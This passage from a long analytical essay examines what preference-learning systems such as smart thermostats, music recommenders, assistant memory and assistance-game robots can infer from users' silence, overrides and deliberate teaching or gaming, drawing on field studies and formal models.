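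Recent office controllers use much the same reasoning. BrainBox AI's *Comfort speaks in more than one way* describes a field trial in an occupied academic building in Ottawa. The company's founder, Jean-Simon Venne, co-wrote the underlying research paper, *Adaptive thermostat preference learning using behaviour nudging and multi-armed bandits* (*Energy & Buildings*, March 2026). The controller uses a multi-armed bandit, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. It makes small changes to the temperature and compares the results. It "wins" if energy use falls without anyone touching the thermostat, and "loses" if someone overrides the change.

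The controller saved up to 12.7% of energy in a zone whose occupants accepted a slightly cooler winter temperature. In another zone, where people wanted it warmer, it kept the temperature higher. It was evidently detecting some real difference between the two groups. Its small changes also give people a new occasion to object, so if they notice a change, their silence is more informative than silence under a schedule that has not changed for months.

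The wins cannot show whether people in the cooler zone liked the temperature or merely tolerated it. The company presents the lack of surveys as an advantage because people tire of them. But without surveys, the absence of overrides is both the controller's training signal and its evidence that people are comfortable.

Simulation partly avoids this problem, because researchers set the simulated people's preferences and can compare them with what the controller learns. *A reinforcement learning approach for thermostat setpoint preference learning* (2024), by Elehwany, Ouf, Venne and colleagues, describes an algorithm trained on the overrides of several kinds of simulated occupant. It learned all their preferences quickly and with few exploratory changes, although the energy savings depended on what they preferred and how erratically they used the thermostat. This is good evidence that the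 algorithm works if people behave like the simulated occupants.

*Human-in-the-Loop AI for HVAC Management Enhancing Comfort and Energy Efficiency* (2025) makes a bolder inference from silence, citing the small number of manual overrides as a sign that its controller has learned what occupants find comfortable. The number of overrides also stays reasonable in a scenario where the controller has no information about whether the room is occupied. In a real office, that result would be hard to interpret, since an empty room produces no overrides at any temperature.

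The following example shows what a controller finds if it lowers the temperature until somebody objects. A person's ideal temperature is 21 degrees Celsius, and they override the controller only if the room is more than 1.5 degrees away from that. The controller starts at 21 and goes down half a degree at a time. The last column shows the same person after they install a phone app that makes overriding easier, so they do it whenever the room is more than 0.5 degrees away from their ideal.

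| Setting | Distance from ideal | At the wall thermostat | With the phone app |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0 | No override | No override |
| 20.5 | 0.5 | No override | No override |
| 20 | 1 | No override | Override |
| 19.5 | 1.5 | No override | Not tried |
| 19 | 2 | Override | Not tried |

The controller settles on 19.5 without the app and on 20.5 with it. The person only installed an app, but they would appear to have come to like a warmer room. Something similar may have happened in Texas when P22 began changing the temperature from her phone.

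If θ is the ideal temperature and k is the discomfort a person will tolerate before acting, the controller finds θ − k. It also finds 19.5 for someone with an ideal of 20 who tolerates half a degree, and repeating the trial will never distinguish them from the first person. In summer, the same method would raise the cooling setting to θ + k. The person in the table, without the app, would then seem to want 19.5 degrees in winter and 22.5 in summer.

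The temperature that people choose when they override would help a controller estimate their ideal. Someone who responds to 19 degrees by setting 21 gives a better indication of that ideal than someone who turns the dial up one notch, but a controller that scores each trial only as a win or a loss ignores the chosen temperature.

If the goal is to use as little energy as possible without prompting anyone to override the controller, 19.5 is the right setting, and the person may even get used to it. But reporting 19.5 as the person's preference is a mistake. BrainBox AI describes what its controller learned as "preferred temperature ranges", which claims more than the overrides can support.

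### Why people leave the thermostat alone

To find out what silence means, researchers have to contact people when they haven't changed a setting, as Pathak and colleagues did with random phone surveys. One respondent gave "Too busy" as a reason, and another wrote that others in the household would complain, which sounds more like a reason to leave a setting alone than to change it. Respondents reported using portable heaters only in the random surveys, not in those that followed a thermostat change, although the difference was not statistically significant. Someone who plugs in a heater is not satisfied with the temperature, but the thermostat receives no override and may even record a warmer room and run the furnace less.

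Kang and colleagues sent people in the same project random surveys about how they felt. Of the 1,492 responses in one analysis, 192 (13%) expressed dissatisfaction with the temperature. The researchers also tested a standard comfort formula that predicts acceptable indoor temperatures from recent outdoor ones. It would have missed 151 of the 192 dissatisfied responses, because the temperature was within the range that the formula predicts 80% of people will accept.

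People can also be silent because they believe the system is doing something it isn't. For *Making Sustainability Sustainable*, Yang, Newman and Forlizzi (2014) went back to nine of the original Nest households in August and September 2013, 12 to 21 months after the owners got the thermostat. They interviewed 15 people, many of whom couldn't remember when they had last checked their schedule or the record of when the heating and cooling had run. Only two said explicitly that they still paid attention to the Nest to save energy.

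In four of the nine households, people were surprised by what their Nest was doing. P4, the Arizona developer who had once walked past the sensor every hour, found that his air conditioning had been running while he was away for the weekend. His "Away" temperature was set to 80 degrees Fahrenheit (27 Celsius), although he let the house reach 85 on ordinary days when he was out. He thought it had been set to 80 since he installed the device, and he had never changed it. A system that treated the unchanged setting as approval would have inferred that he wanted the house cooler when he was away for the weekend than when he was out on an ordinary day.

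After leaving home one Friday, P14 checked his phone and saw that the Nest was in Away mode. He assumed it would stay there, but the cooling came on during the weekend. P23 thought her Nest sensed when she and her husband were at home and knew what temperature they liked. Her husband, P15, then discovered that one of their two Nests had no schedule, even though its learning feature was on. A year earlier, he had told the researchers that he liked to see what the thermostat was doing whenever he walked by.

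One participant, P1, hadn't looked at his schedule for about a year. "I just have faith in it," he said. When the researchers asked why, he explained that it was computerised and fancy and lit up when he put his hand near it. His silence was evidence of trust, but he readily admitted that he didn't know whether that trust was justified.

Effort matters even when people know about a problem. P24 could describe two changes to his schedule that would save energy, but he had so little reason to touch the thermostat that he forgot to make them. When P22 learned that the Nest had been running while she was out, she said she might start checking it before she left for the day, but quickly admitted that she wouldn't.

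Nine households are too few to estimate how common any of this is, and those who agreed to another interview may differ from those who didn't. P4 and P14 were surprised by energy wasted while nobody was home to feel uncomfortable. Their silence could be quite good evidence about the temperature they liked in the evening, even if it was no evidence about the weekends they spent elsewhere. P6, who said after 15 months that the Nest had learned pretty well what his household liked, may have been right.

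Yang and colleagues had also collected diaries from owners of conventional thermostats, and one of these shows how an objection can fail to reach the device. A woman who normally turned the heating up from 64 to 70 degrees when she got home forgot to do so, and realised only after her husband had come home two days in a row and said it was cold. Because he told her instead of changing the setting, a learning thermostat would have recorded two evenings at 64 with no override.

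Inattention can last for years. In *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How* (2026), Méndez, Meier and colleagues examined records from 1,263 Ecobee thermostats in California between 2017 and 2025. They classed 63.4% of the households as using only the device's three default schedules (Home, Sleep and Away), with little difference in temperature between the schedules. This group's settings didn't drift over the nine years and showed no detectable response to the pandemic in 2020, when many people began spending their weekdays at home. The researchers infer that these households set up the thermostat once and never came back to it.

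This is plausible, but a flat line for 801 households could hide changes in opposite directions. Keeping the standard schedules also doesn't prove that a household wasn't paying attention. Another 3.2% of households used the same three schedules to lower their heating to about 65 degrees when at home, 60 when asleep and 58 when away, and they must have chosen those temperatures deliberately.

The more often uncomfortable people leave the thermostat alone, the weaker the evidence of comfort from an evening without an adjustment. Suppose a system starts with even odds that someone is comfortable, and comfortable people never touch the dial. If its designers assume that uncomfortable people leave the dial alone on only 10% of evenings, each evening without an adjustment multiplies the odds of comfort by 10, and three of them raise the probability to 99.9%. If uncomfortable people really leave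 it alone on 80% of evenings, the multiplier is 1.25, and the probability after three evenings should be only 66%. Someone who has stopped thinking about the thermostat never adjusts it, even when uncomfortable, so the multiplier is 1 and a year without adjustments doesn't change the odds.

### People override their own schedules

*The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies* (Brandon, Clapp and colleagues, 2022) reports two randomised experiments in California with smart thermostats that relied on people to enter the schedule they wanted. The researchers recruited 1,385 households in shopping centres, markets and festivals, and offered a randomly chosen half a free Honeywell smart thermostat. The others kept what they had. The new thermostats were programmable and could be controlled from a phone. They learned how quickly the heating and cooling changed the temperature of the house, to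 time the switch from one setting to the next, but they did not learn what people wanted.

Over 18 months, the smart thermostats reduced electricity use by 0.09% and increased gas use by 1.70%, and neither effect was statistically distinguishable from zero. Engineering estimates for similar Californian homes had predicted savings of 1.3% for electricity and 4.0% for gas. Overrides help to explain the difference. In a log of the first seven months from 372 of the households, the average scheduled temperatures were in line with official energy-saving advice, but people overrode them nearly 1.7 times a day, usually with a setting that used more energy.

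These people could write their own schedules, so their overrides were not protests against an algorithm's bad guess. They set a schedule by what they expect to want, or think they ought to want, on a typical Tuesday, and override it when they want something different on a particular Tuesday because they have come home early or feel cold. The override is not necessarily the true preference just because it comes later and takes some effort, since the person who wrote the thrifty schedule may have meant it too.

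When someone made a temporary change that used less energy than the schedule, the thermostat showed a prompt offering to make it permanent, but it showed no prompt for changes that used more. If people accepted even a few of these offers, their schedules would have used less energy over time, and anyone who read only the schedules could have mistaken the prompt's effect for a growing preference for saving energy.

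Brandon and colleagues also sorted the households by how economical their schedules and overrides were. The economical households used less energy than the control group, and the difference matched the savings the engineers had predicted. This does not show that the thermostat would save energy for anyone who stopped overriding it, because the researchers grouped households by what they did after receiving it. Households that choose economical settings may also have used less energy with their old thermostats. The researchers warn against reading the comparison as causal.

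Some owners may have used the thermostats to make their homes more comfortable, and energy meters do not measure comfort. The missing savings are therefore also not evidence that the thermostats served their owners badly.

### Overrides when a utility changes the setting

Many electricity companies pay customers to let them adjust their thermostats for a few hours when demand is high. On a hot afternoon the company might raise the cooling setting by several degrees. Customers can nearly always override the change, though they may lose the payment. Kang and colleagues cite a 2017 evaluation of a Massachusetts programme in which up to 30% of customers overrode the change. Méndez and colleagues, drawing on earlier studies, report that overrides eliminate nearly half of the potential reduction in demand.

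The 30% is a share of customers, while the half is a share of the electricity the programme could have saved. An override 15 minutes into a four-hour event loses almost all of that customer's savings, but one in the last half-hour loses very little. If people reverse large changes fastest, as Kane and Sharma's model implies, larger temperature changes made by a utility may not last as long. Kang and colleagues caution that people may not respond to a utility's change as they do to an ordinary one, and plan to simulate such events in the homes they are monitoring.

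Override rates also describe only the customers who sign up. Hydro One, Ontario's largest electricity distributor, has tested whether a postcard, alone or with an email, will persuade more customers to join its thermostat programme (Users TCP, 2026). Customers who needed persuading may well override at a different rate from those who joined unprompted.

The customers who don't override are no easier to interpret than the quiet Nest owners, and the payment gives them an extra reason for silence. In terms of the worked example, it raises k. Someone who likes 24 degrees in summer and would normally act at anything above 25.5 might sit through 27 for the money. (If the payment depends on how much electricity they normally use, they may also have a reason to inflate that figure.) A thermostat that kept learning during the event would record several hours at 27 degrees without an override, and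 unless it had some record of the payment, nothing in its data would count against trying 27 again the next day.

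## Teaching the system what one wants

Customers who sit through a hot afternoon for a payment would do the same whether or not the thermostat was learning. Other people put up with discomfort to teach the thermostat, because they don't want it to learn from an exception.

### When it pays to leave the dial alone

Cen and colleagues define naive and strategic users by the policy each follows, meaning a rule that gives a behaviour B for every item Z the platform might offer. If U(Z, B) is the user's payoff, the two policies are:

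Naive: choose the B that maximises U(Z, B)

Strategic: choose the policy that maximises E[ U(Z₁, B₁) + U(Z₂, B₂) + … + U(Z_T, B_T) ]

E stands for the expected value. The strategic user compares whole policies by the items each would draw from the algorithm over T steps.

Suppose an owner comes home soaked from the rain and wants the room warmer than usual. The extra warmth is worth 2 units to her tonight. She expects the thermostat to repeat the change on the next five evenings, when the room will be too warm for her and she will lose 0.5 units each time. Turning the dial up would give her a total of 2 − (5 × 0.5) = −0.5, and leaving it alone would give her 0. A strategic owner therefore leaves the dial alone and puts on a jumper, whereas a naive owner turns it up because she considers only tonight's benefit.

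A thermostat that treats silence as satisfaction records her as content, but her silence shows only that the extra warmth was worth less than 2.5 units to her. She left a misleading record of that evening to keep the schedule right for the next five.

Her choice depends on how likely she thinks the thermostat is to repeat the change. If she puts that probability at p, her expected loss is 2.5p, and turning the dial up is worthwhile when p is below 0.8. Under the three-day rule in Nest's patent, one warm evening would not change a running schedule, so she would have no reason to wear the jumper instead. An easy way to undo the change would also alter her choice. If she can turn the dial up and delete the new setting afterwards for 0.3 units of effort, she gains 1.7, and the thermostat has a record of what she wanted tonight and what she doesn't want repeated.

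The model assumes that users settle on a policy and a belief about the algorithm before they start. But P17, the Minnesota owner, began rationing his adjustments only after he saw the schedule his first week had produced. The model also assigns each item a value independently of the others, so it cannot represent a listener who enjoys a song but would not enjoy ten more like it.

### The music-player experiment

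On a real platform, people's behaviour changes their recommendations, which then change their behaviour. This makes it hard to tell whether someone is steering the algorithm or just reacting to different songs. Cen and colleagues avoided this problem by using a music player that picked songs at random, regardless of what participants did, and varying only what they told the participants.

The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 with extreme scores. They told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end, and told the others that the study was about what music people like in general. In the model's terms, the promise of recommendations gave the first group a longer T.

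Everyone then spent five minutes listening to songs and using the player as they would Spotify or a similar service. Before a second five-minute session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. They gave the rest no new information.

In the second session, the likes group rated an average of 11.7 songs with the like or dislike button, and the listening-time group rated 6.4. (The ratio is about 1.8, though the paper's summary gives 1.9.) The likes group rated 2.9 more songs than participants who had no new information, and the listening-time group rated 3.0 fewer. The instructions to the listening-time group did not mention the buttons. These participants had probably assumed from their experience of other services that ratings mattered, and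 used the buttons less once they heard that something else mattered more.

When people were promised recommendations, they made on average 3.6 more ratings, 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds of a song and 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls. They also spent roughly a fifth less time on each song on average. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to give the algorithm more to learn from, as the strategic policy predicts. People who skip quickly also hear more songs and so have more chances to rate them, but the researchers say that counting ratings per song does not change their interpretation.

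What participants heard about the algorithm did not significantly affect quick skips, clicks on the other controls or average listening time. People who wanted to use listening time as a signal might have stayed longer on songs they liked and left the others sooner, making their listening times vary more. Listening times did vary more in the listening-time group, and less in the likes group, than among people given no new information, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.06 for each).

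The researchers also found no strong evidence that the two treatments interacted. The description of the algorithm changed behaviour by about as much among people who expected no recommendations as among those who expected some. If people rate songs to get better recommendations, it should have mattered more to the second group. Cen and colleagues acknowledge that people who steer their own music service may do the same in a study out of habit. Another possible explanation is experimenter demand, in which participants do what they think the researchers want.

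The researchers argue that demand effects can't account for the results. Each participant read only one description of the study's purpose, so it would have been hard to guess what the researchers were comparing. The promise of recommendations also increased clicks on controls that the instructions never mentioned, and it added 5.6 quick skips among participants under 35 but only 1.3 among older ones.

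The effects of the promise are the best evidence against demand effects. The fall in ratings in the listening-time group is weaker evidence, because participants eager to please the researchers might also have used the buttons less after hearing that listening time mattered more. The researchers also cite the change in how much listening times varied in the likes group. They call it significant, but its p-value is 0.06.

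Even if experimenter demand played a part, participants' behaviour still depended on what they heard about the algorithm, so the exogeneity assumption failed. Demand would matter more for whether the result carries over to Spotify, where no researcher is watching. Cen and colleagues leave open whether strategic behaviour gets people better recommendations.

### Steering a feed outside the laboratory

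After the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to the algorithms they use in daily life, or hide things from them. About 47% described doing so, 28% did not, and 25% gave unclear answers. These figures are rough, because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions and the share it counted as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have encouraged people to say yes.

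One participant hated a song by the punk band Blink-182 but gave it a thumbs-up to hear more punk. A system that treated the rating as an opinion of the song would wrongly infer that the participant liked it, though it would be right to recommend more punk. Others said they avoided pressing "like" on a song they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of the same artist. Another participant was afraid that a friend's searches on their phone would affect their music recommendations, so they tried to limit those searches. This person anticipated the kind of problem that P16 had with his thermostat when his daughter visited.

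Some answers described resisting the system rather than teaching it. To be "purposefully unpredictable", one YouTube user clicked "like" on videos they disliked and "dislike" on videos they liked, and left the room while other videos played. They used their list of subscriptions to find what they wanted to watch.

For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) interviewed 34 users of Chinese platforms such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and Xiaohongshu, an app for sharing posts and videos. Recommendation researchers usually distinguish explicit feedback, such as marking a post "Not interested", from implicit feedback, such as watching or skipping it. Li and colleagues add "intentional implicit feedback", meaning ordinary actions people take partly to influence the algorithm.

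To steer their feeds, 20 participants ignored or swiped past posts, 19 searched for a topic, 14 clicked on posts to get more like them, and 12 stopped using a platform or switched to another. Only two said they liked posts for this purpose, while 21 had used "Not interested". Most of the participants were aged 18 to 25, and the researchers had chosen active users, so these numbers don't indicate how common the habits are. But they suggest that an experiment focused on likes could miss much of the teaching people do.

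Not pressing a button can be strategic too. P07 in this study believed that if many people marked a post "Not interested", it might not reach the people who needed it, so she swiped past instead. A system that inferred mild interest because she didn't press the button would have been wrong, since she held back out of concern for other people.

Teaching did not always work. P11 had repeatedly searched for and clicked on posts about the anime series *Haikyuu!!*. When she moved on to another series and searched for that instead, the platform kept recommending *Haikyuu!!*. A model that adds up evidence of a fixed preference can behave this way, because a few new searches do not outweigh a long record of old ones. P12 thought that the platform reduced unwanted posts a little at a time to test whether she noticed, so she had to keep objecting. Repeated objections would have worked equally well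 if the platform was merely slow to learn.

Field experiments have addressed related questions, but not this one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large randomised trial of a content-moderation campaign meant to promote social good. The recommendation algorithm learned from the behaviour the campaign prompted, and users' feeds stayed more engaging after the campaign ended. This is good evidence that an algorithm can treat a response to a temporary event as a lasting preference. But the trial did not test whether users were trying to influence the algorithm, so it cannot replace a field version of the music-player experiment.

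### Telling an assistant what to remember

Assistants such as ChatGPT can keep notes about their users from one conversation to the next. Users can say what to remember and for how long, which should make these assistants easier to teach than a thermostat, but most of the notes do not come from such requests.

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, analysed the ChatGPT histories of 80 regular users, 65 of whom had stored memories. Users had asked for only 84 of the 2,050 memories (4%), and ChatGPT had created the rest without a request. The researchers searched for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", so they may have missed requests phrased differently. They judged that 84% of the memories were directly grounded in what the user had said, but a memory that accurately reflects a conversation can be a poor guide to what someone will want later.

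*Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested this with five models by adding a passing remark to a chat about something unrelated, such as organising a garage or planning a dinner menu, and then letting the model write its own notes. The models turned the remark into a lasting trait. Depending on the model, 78% to 100% of the notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms, compared with at most 5% without the remark.

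The effect on later answers was much less consistent. After a chat with the remark, DeepSeek left out information that mattered to a decision 8 percentage points more often than after the same chat without it. The effect was about half as large and of borderline significance for Claude Haiku, and it was not significant for the other three models. Gemini's answers left out more after a chat without the remark than with no earlier chat, so notes can affect an answer even when they contain no mistaken trait.

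Users who know that a system may treat a passing remark as a lasting trait have a reason not to make it. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 Chinese users and found several ways of holding back. Participant P5 left out significant personal details. P17 found that an assistant kept changing his code to meet the first requirement he had given it, and escaped this by starting "a completely new environment". P10 complained that the system showed which memory it had updated but not which memories it was using, which would make it hard for users to tell whether their teaching had worked.

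Many users also misunderstood what they were teaching. P1 and P5 thought the assistant remembered things only within a single conversation, and P16 wondered whether past chats became training data for the model. Someone who thought memory ended with the conversation would have no reason to hold back a remark because of its effect on later ones, while someone who suspected that chats became training data might hold back much more than necessary.

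Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 incidents from 146 people who had told an assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. Someone might, for example, want an assistant to remember that they work in technology but not that they are looking for a new job. Some repeatedly deleted information or asked the assistant to forget it, but still didn't know whether it was gone. They had reason to doubt it, since *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) shows that asking ChatGPT to forget something does not remove it. The paper also shows that deleting a single message may not be enough, because later replies can still reveal what it said.

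Xu and colleagues built a system called Fence that lets people choose in advance from 15 categories, such as health or romantic relationships. Fence keeps any conversation that touches on the chosen categories out of the assistant's memory, so someone can ask for help with a problem without teaching the assistant that the problem is part of who they are. Fifteen people tried it and said it was clearer and more trustworthy than deleting memories afterwards. The sessions lasted an hour and used invented scenarios, so they don't show whether people would keep their choices up to date.

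### When teaching is the best policy

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that designers should expect people to hold back or exaggerate, even if this may seem a nuisance to a designer who wants accurate data. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that a person acts as well as possible for their own immediate purposes, as though no machine were learning from them. But making coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher would also show the robot where the spare coffee is kept and explain what to do if the pot is left on the heat.

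Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning treats the situation as a game for two players, a human and a robot. Both know the state of the world and observe each other's actions, but only the human knows the preference θ. They receive the same reward, which depends on θ, and the best pair of policies maximises its expected total:

J = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, hₜ, rₜ; θ) ]

At step t, sₜ is the state of the world, hₜ is the human's action and rₜ is the robot's. R is the reward they share, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later rewards less weight. Because they share the reward, both benefit when the human teaches the robot θ.

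In the paper's example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where all values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally likely beforehand. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51, and the robot assumes that they make whatever is worth most to them immediately. If they make two staples, the robot infers that a paperclip is worth between 0 and 0.5, or 0.25 on average. It then expects 90 staples to be worth 67.5 and 50 of each to be worth 50, so it makes the staples. If the person makes one of each, the robot infers that they value the two equally, and makes 50 of each.

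| The person makes | Value now | The robot makes | Value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

The person does better to make one of each. Making two staples gains them 0.02 more at first, but it leads the robot to infer a much stronger preference for staples than they have, and the robot's response leaves them 4.10 worse off.

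The same sums show when teaching is worthwhile. Making one of each leads to a total value of 51 whatever θ is, because a paperclip and a staple together are worth 1. Making two staples leads to 92 staples, worth 92(1 − θ), and making two paperclips leads to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ. One of each is therefore best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Someone who considered only the immediate value would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5.

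Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching in a simulation in which a human steers a robot around a grid and the robot then navigates by itself. An expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teaching demonstration visited both rewarding areas. Across 500 randomly chosen sets of preferences, the robot did better after teaching than after expert demonstrations. It learned best from teaching when it expected the human to be fairly reliable but not perfect, corresponding to a middling β in the noisy-choice model.

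The humans in these tests were programs that calculated how to teach a particular learning algorithm. The theory shows that teaching can be worthwhile, but not that real people will do it well. The best pair of policies requires the person and the system to coordinate perfectly in advance, which the researchers say is clearly infeasible in practice. The theory also assumes that both want the same thing, whereas a platform may earn money from time its users would rather have spent elsewhere.

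### When the system expects a teacher

If people teach, a system could learn more by assuming that they do. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, investigated what happens when this assumption is wrong. A literal human acts directly on their preferences, while a teaching (or "pedagogic") human also chooses actions to reveal those preferences. A literal robot assumes the human is literal, and a teaching robot assumes the human is teaching.

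In one example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to work out from a demonstration whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, but a teaching human always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and the human takes the pavement. A robot that assumes the human is literal lowers the probability that grass is allowed to one third. A robot that assumes the human is teaching lowers it to zero, because a teacher would have crossed the grass. If the human was actually literal, the second robot is certain that grass is forbidden and may be wrong.

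A thermostat could make the same mistake. If it is designed on the assumption that owners turn the dial only for changes they want repeated, it will treat a single adjustment as a lasting preference. An owner who turned up the heat only because they were cold that evening will then find the house too warm on several later evenings.

Milli and Dragan prove that wrongly expecting a teacher is never better, and may be worse, than wrongly expecting a literal human. Let H₀ and R₀ be the literal human and robot, H₁ and R₁ the teaching ones, and U the payoff they share. Then:

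U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because the teaching robot is by definition the best partner for the teaching human. The second holds because the teaching human does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal human does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for the literal human. So a teaching human with a literal robot, U(H₁, R₀), does at least as well as a literal human with a teaching robot, U(H₀, R₁).

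The proof holds even if people teach imperfectly, as long as their teaching does not make things worse. The owner in the jumper may not meet this condition. If her thermostat would never have repeated a single change, she gave up 2 units of warmth and taught it nothing useful.

Milli and Dragan compared real people with the theory using data from an earlier experiment with 60 participants on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Participants moved through a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or lost them 2 points per tile. One group earned points only for its own moves. The researchers told the other group that a learner would watch their route and then play on a different grid, and that participants would earn the learner's points as well as their own. People in this group were more likely to visit several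 safe colours and to loop over safe tiles, apparently to show which colours were safe.

Milli and Dragan then had literal and teaching robots infer from these routes which colours were safe. As the proof predicts, a teaching robot paired with literal people did significantly worse than a literal robot paired with people who were trying to teach. More surprisingly, when people were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the teaching robot, though not significantly so. The teaching robot did better in simulations where the humans followed the teaching model exactly.

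Real teachers evidently differed from the teaching model. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who played only for themselves, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those asked to teach. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% taught and the rest were literal, the teaching robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, because at 90% the teaching robot would still have beaten the literal one. Real people must also have differed from the model in ways that the researchers did not identify.

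Giving the robot a more accurate human model may not improve its inferences about what people want. Milli and Dragan tried a model that mixed literal and teaching behaviour. It predicted people's moves much better, but the robot's inferences did not improve. They show with a small numerical example that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring the preference behind it.

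Their numbers can be applied to a thermostat. Suppose one household prefers 20 degrees and another prefers 22, and the record covers nine evenings. The first household turns the dial down on two evenings and leaves it alone on one. The second turns it up on four and leaves it alone on two. Two human models agree that the first household turns the dial down two thirds of the time and otherwise leaves it alone. They disagree about the second:

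| | Second household turns the dial up | Second household leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Model B | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Model A predicts the record better, giving it four times the probability that model B does. Under either model, turning the dial up or down identifies the household, so only the three evenings when no one turned it are hard to interpret. One of these came from the first household and two from the second. Model A gives each household a probability of one half on each evening, so its probability of identifying all three correctly is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 12.5%. Model B gives the second household a probability of two thirds on each, so its probability of identifying all three is higher, at 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3, or about 14.8%. Model B is wrong about how often the second household turns the dial up, but that mistake doesn't affect any of its inferences.

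Later work has made more progress with models that learn from people's behaviour. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without telling it which house they wanted. There were more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work. The researchers call this an assistance game, a broader term for the kind of game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described. Their most effective models of human behaviour combined imitating people's moves with planning.

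With a simulated person, the assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with its help, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human assistant. It could learn from corrections, such as when it had built the walls too high and the player broke one block, and it then removed the others at that height. A correction in Minecraft is easier to interpret than a turn of a thermostat's dial, because the player wants the same finished house throughout the game.

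Laidlaw and colleagues assume for simplicity that the person's next move depends on the goal and the current state of the game, but not on the players' earlier moves. Their model therefore cannot directly represent someone who, like P17, changes how they teach after noticing that the system has misunderstood.

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of relying on ever more elaborate assumptions about the teacher. Theory gives this some support. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) notes that finding the best pair of policies is computationally intractable in general, even when the players want the same thing. For games in which the players must learn to communicate, it proposes methods in which one player's behaviour changes more steadily than the other's. A thermostat would be an everyday version of this if it kept its learning rules fixed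 while its owner worked them out, and if the owner could see what it had learned.

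## Gaming a system that infers preferences

An owner who can see how a thermostat learns can more easily teach it or mislead it. Gaming helps the person only if the system infers something false, so one way to tell it from teaching is to ask whether the person would lose anything if the system learned the truth. The owner who put on a jumper to keep an exception out of the schedule would have lost nothing. The tenant who wants 21 degrees Celsius but sets 24, to raise the average with a housemate's 18, would lose the extra warmth.

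People who seek privacy want the system to infer nothing about them. Someone who looks up an illness on a friend's phone may lead their own search engine to treat them as healthy, but they would be just as happy if it inferred nothing about their health. Honest resistance, such as switching the learning off, gives the system no false evidence. The YouTube user who pressed "like" on videos they disliked did give false evidence, but was trying to stay unpredictable and did not need the platform to reach any particular wrong conclusion.

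### Exaggerated and hidden preferences

The tenant who wants 21 but sets 24 is gaming the thermostat, even though they do want a warmer room than the housemate, because the thermostat infers the wrong temperature and the tenant benefits from the error. Honest settings of 21 and 18 would average 19.5, but the false one brings the room to 21. It is less clear whether this is unfair, because the dial doesn't record how much each person minds. If the tenant is miserable at 19.5 and the housemate hardly cares, the exaggeration may lead to a better temperature than honesty would.

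The housemate can do the same. To bring the average back to 18, the housemate has to set 12, and to counter that, the tenant has to set 30. If the dial runs from 10 to 30, they end up setting those two extremes and the room settles at 20. That is half a degree from where it would have been if both had been honest, and the thermostat has wrongly recorded that one person wants 30 degrees and the other wants 10.

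Hiding a taste is harder to classify because the same action can be teaching, privacy-seeking or gaming. A man who finds gambling videos hard to resist might swipe past them so that he will see fewer. This misleads a platform that is trying to predict what he would watch, but teaches one that is trying to estimate what he wants it to recommend. He would be seeking privacy if he were hiding the taste from relatives who share his screen, and gaming if he were hiding it from an insurer that charges gamblers more.

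### Payments for using less than normal

Gaming is easiest to document where an inference leads directly to a payment. Some electricity programmes pay customers to use less when demand is high. Nobody can measure what a customer would have used without the payment, so the programme estimates this baseline from use on earlier days and pays the customer for every unit below it. The method assumes that people's use on ordinary days does not depend on the baseline it will produce, which is a version of the exogeneity assumption.

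Suppose a household normally uses 3 kilowatt-hours (kWh) during the relevant hours and really cuts this to 2 when the company asks. The company pays $1 for each kWh below the household's average over the last ten ordinary days, so an honest household earns $1 per event. If the household uses an extra 2 kWh during those hours on each of the ten days, its baseline rises to 5. The extra electricity costs $3 at 15 cents per kWh, and the household now earns $3 per event instead of $1. Compared with being honest, it is $1 worse off after one event and $1 better off after two, if the same ten days set the baseline for both.

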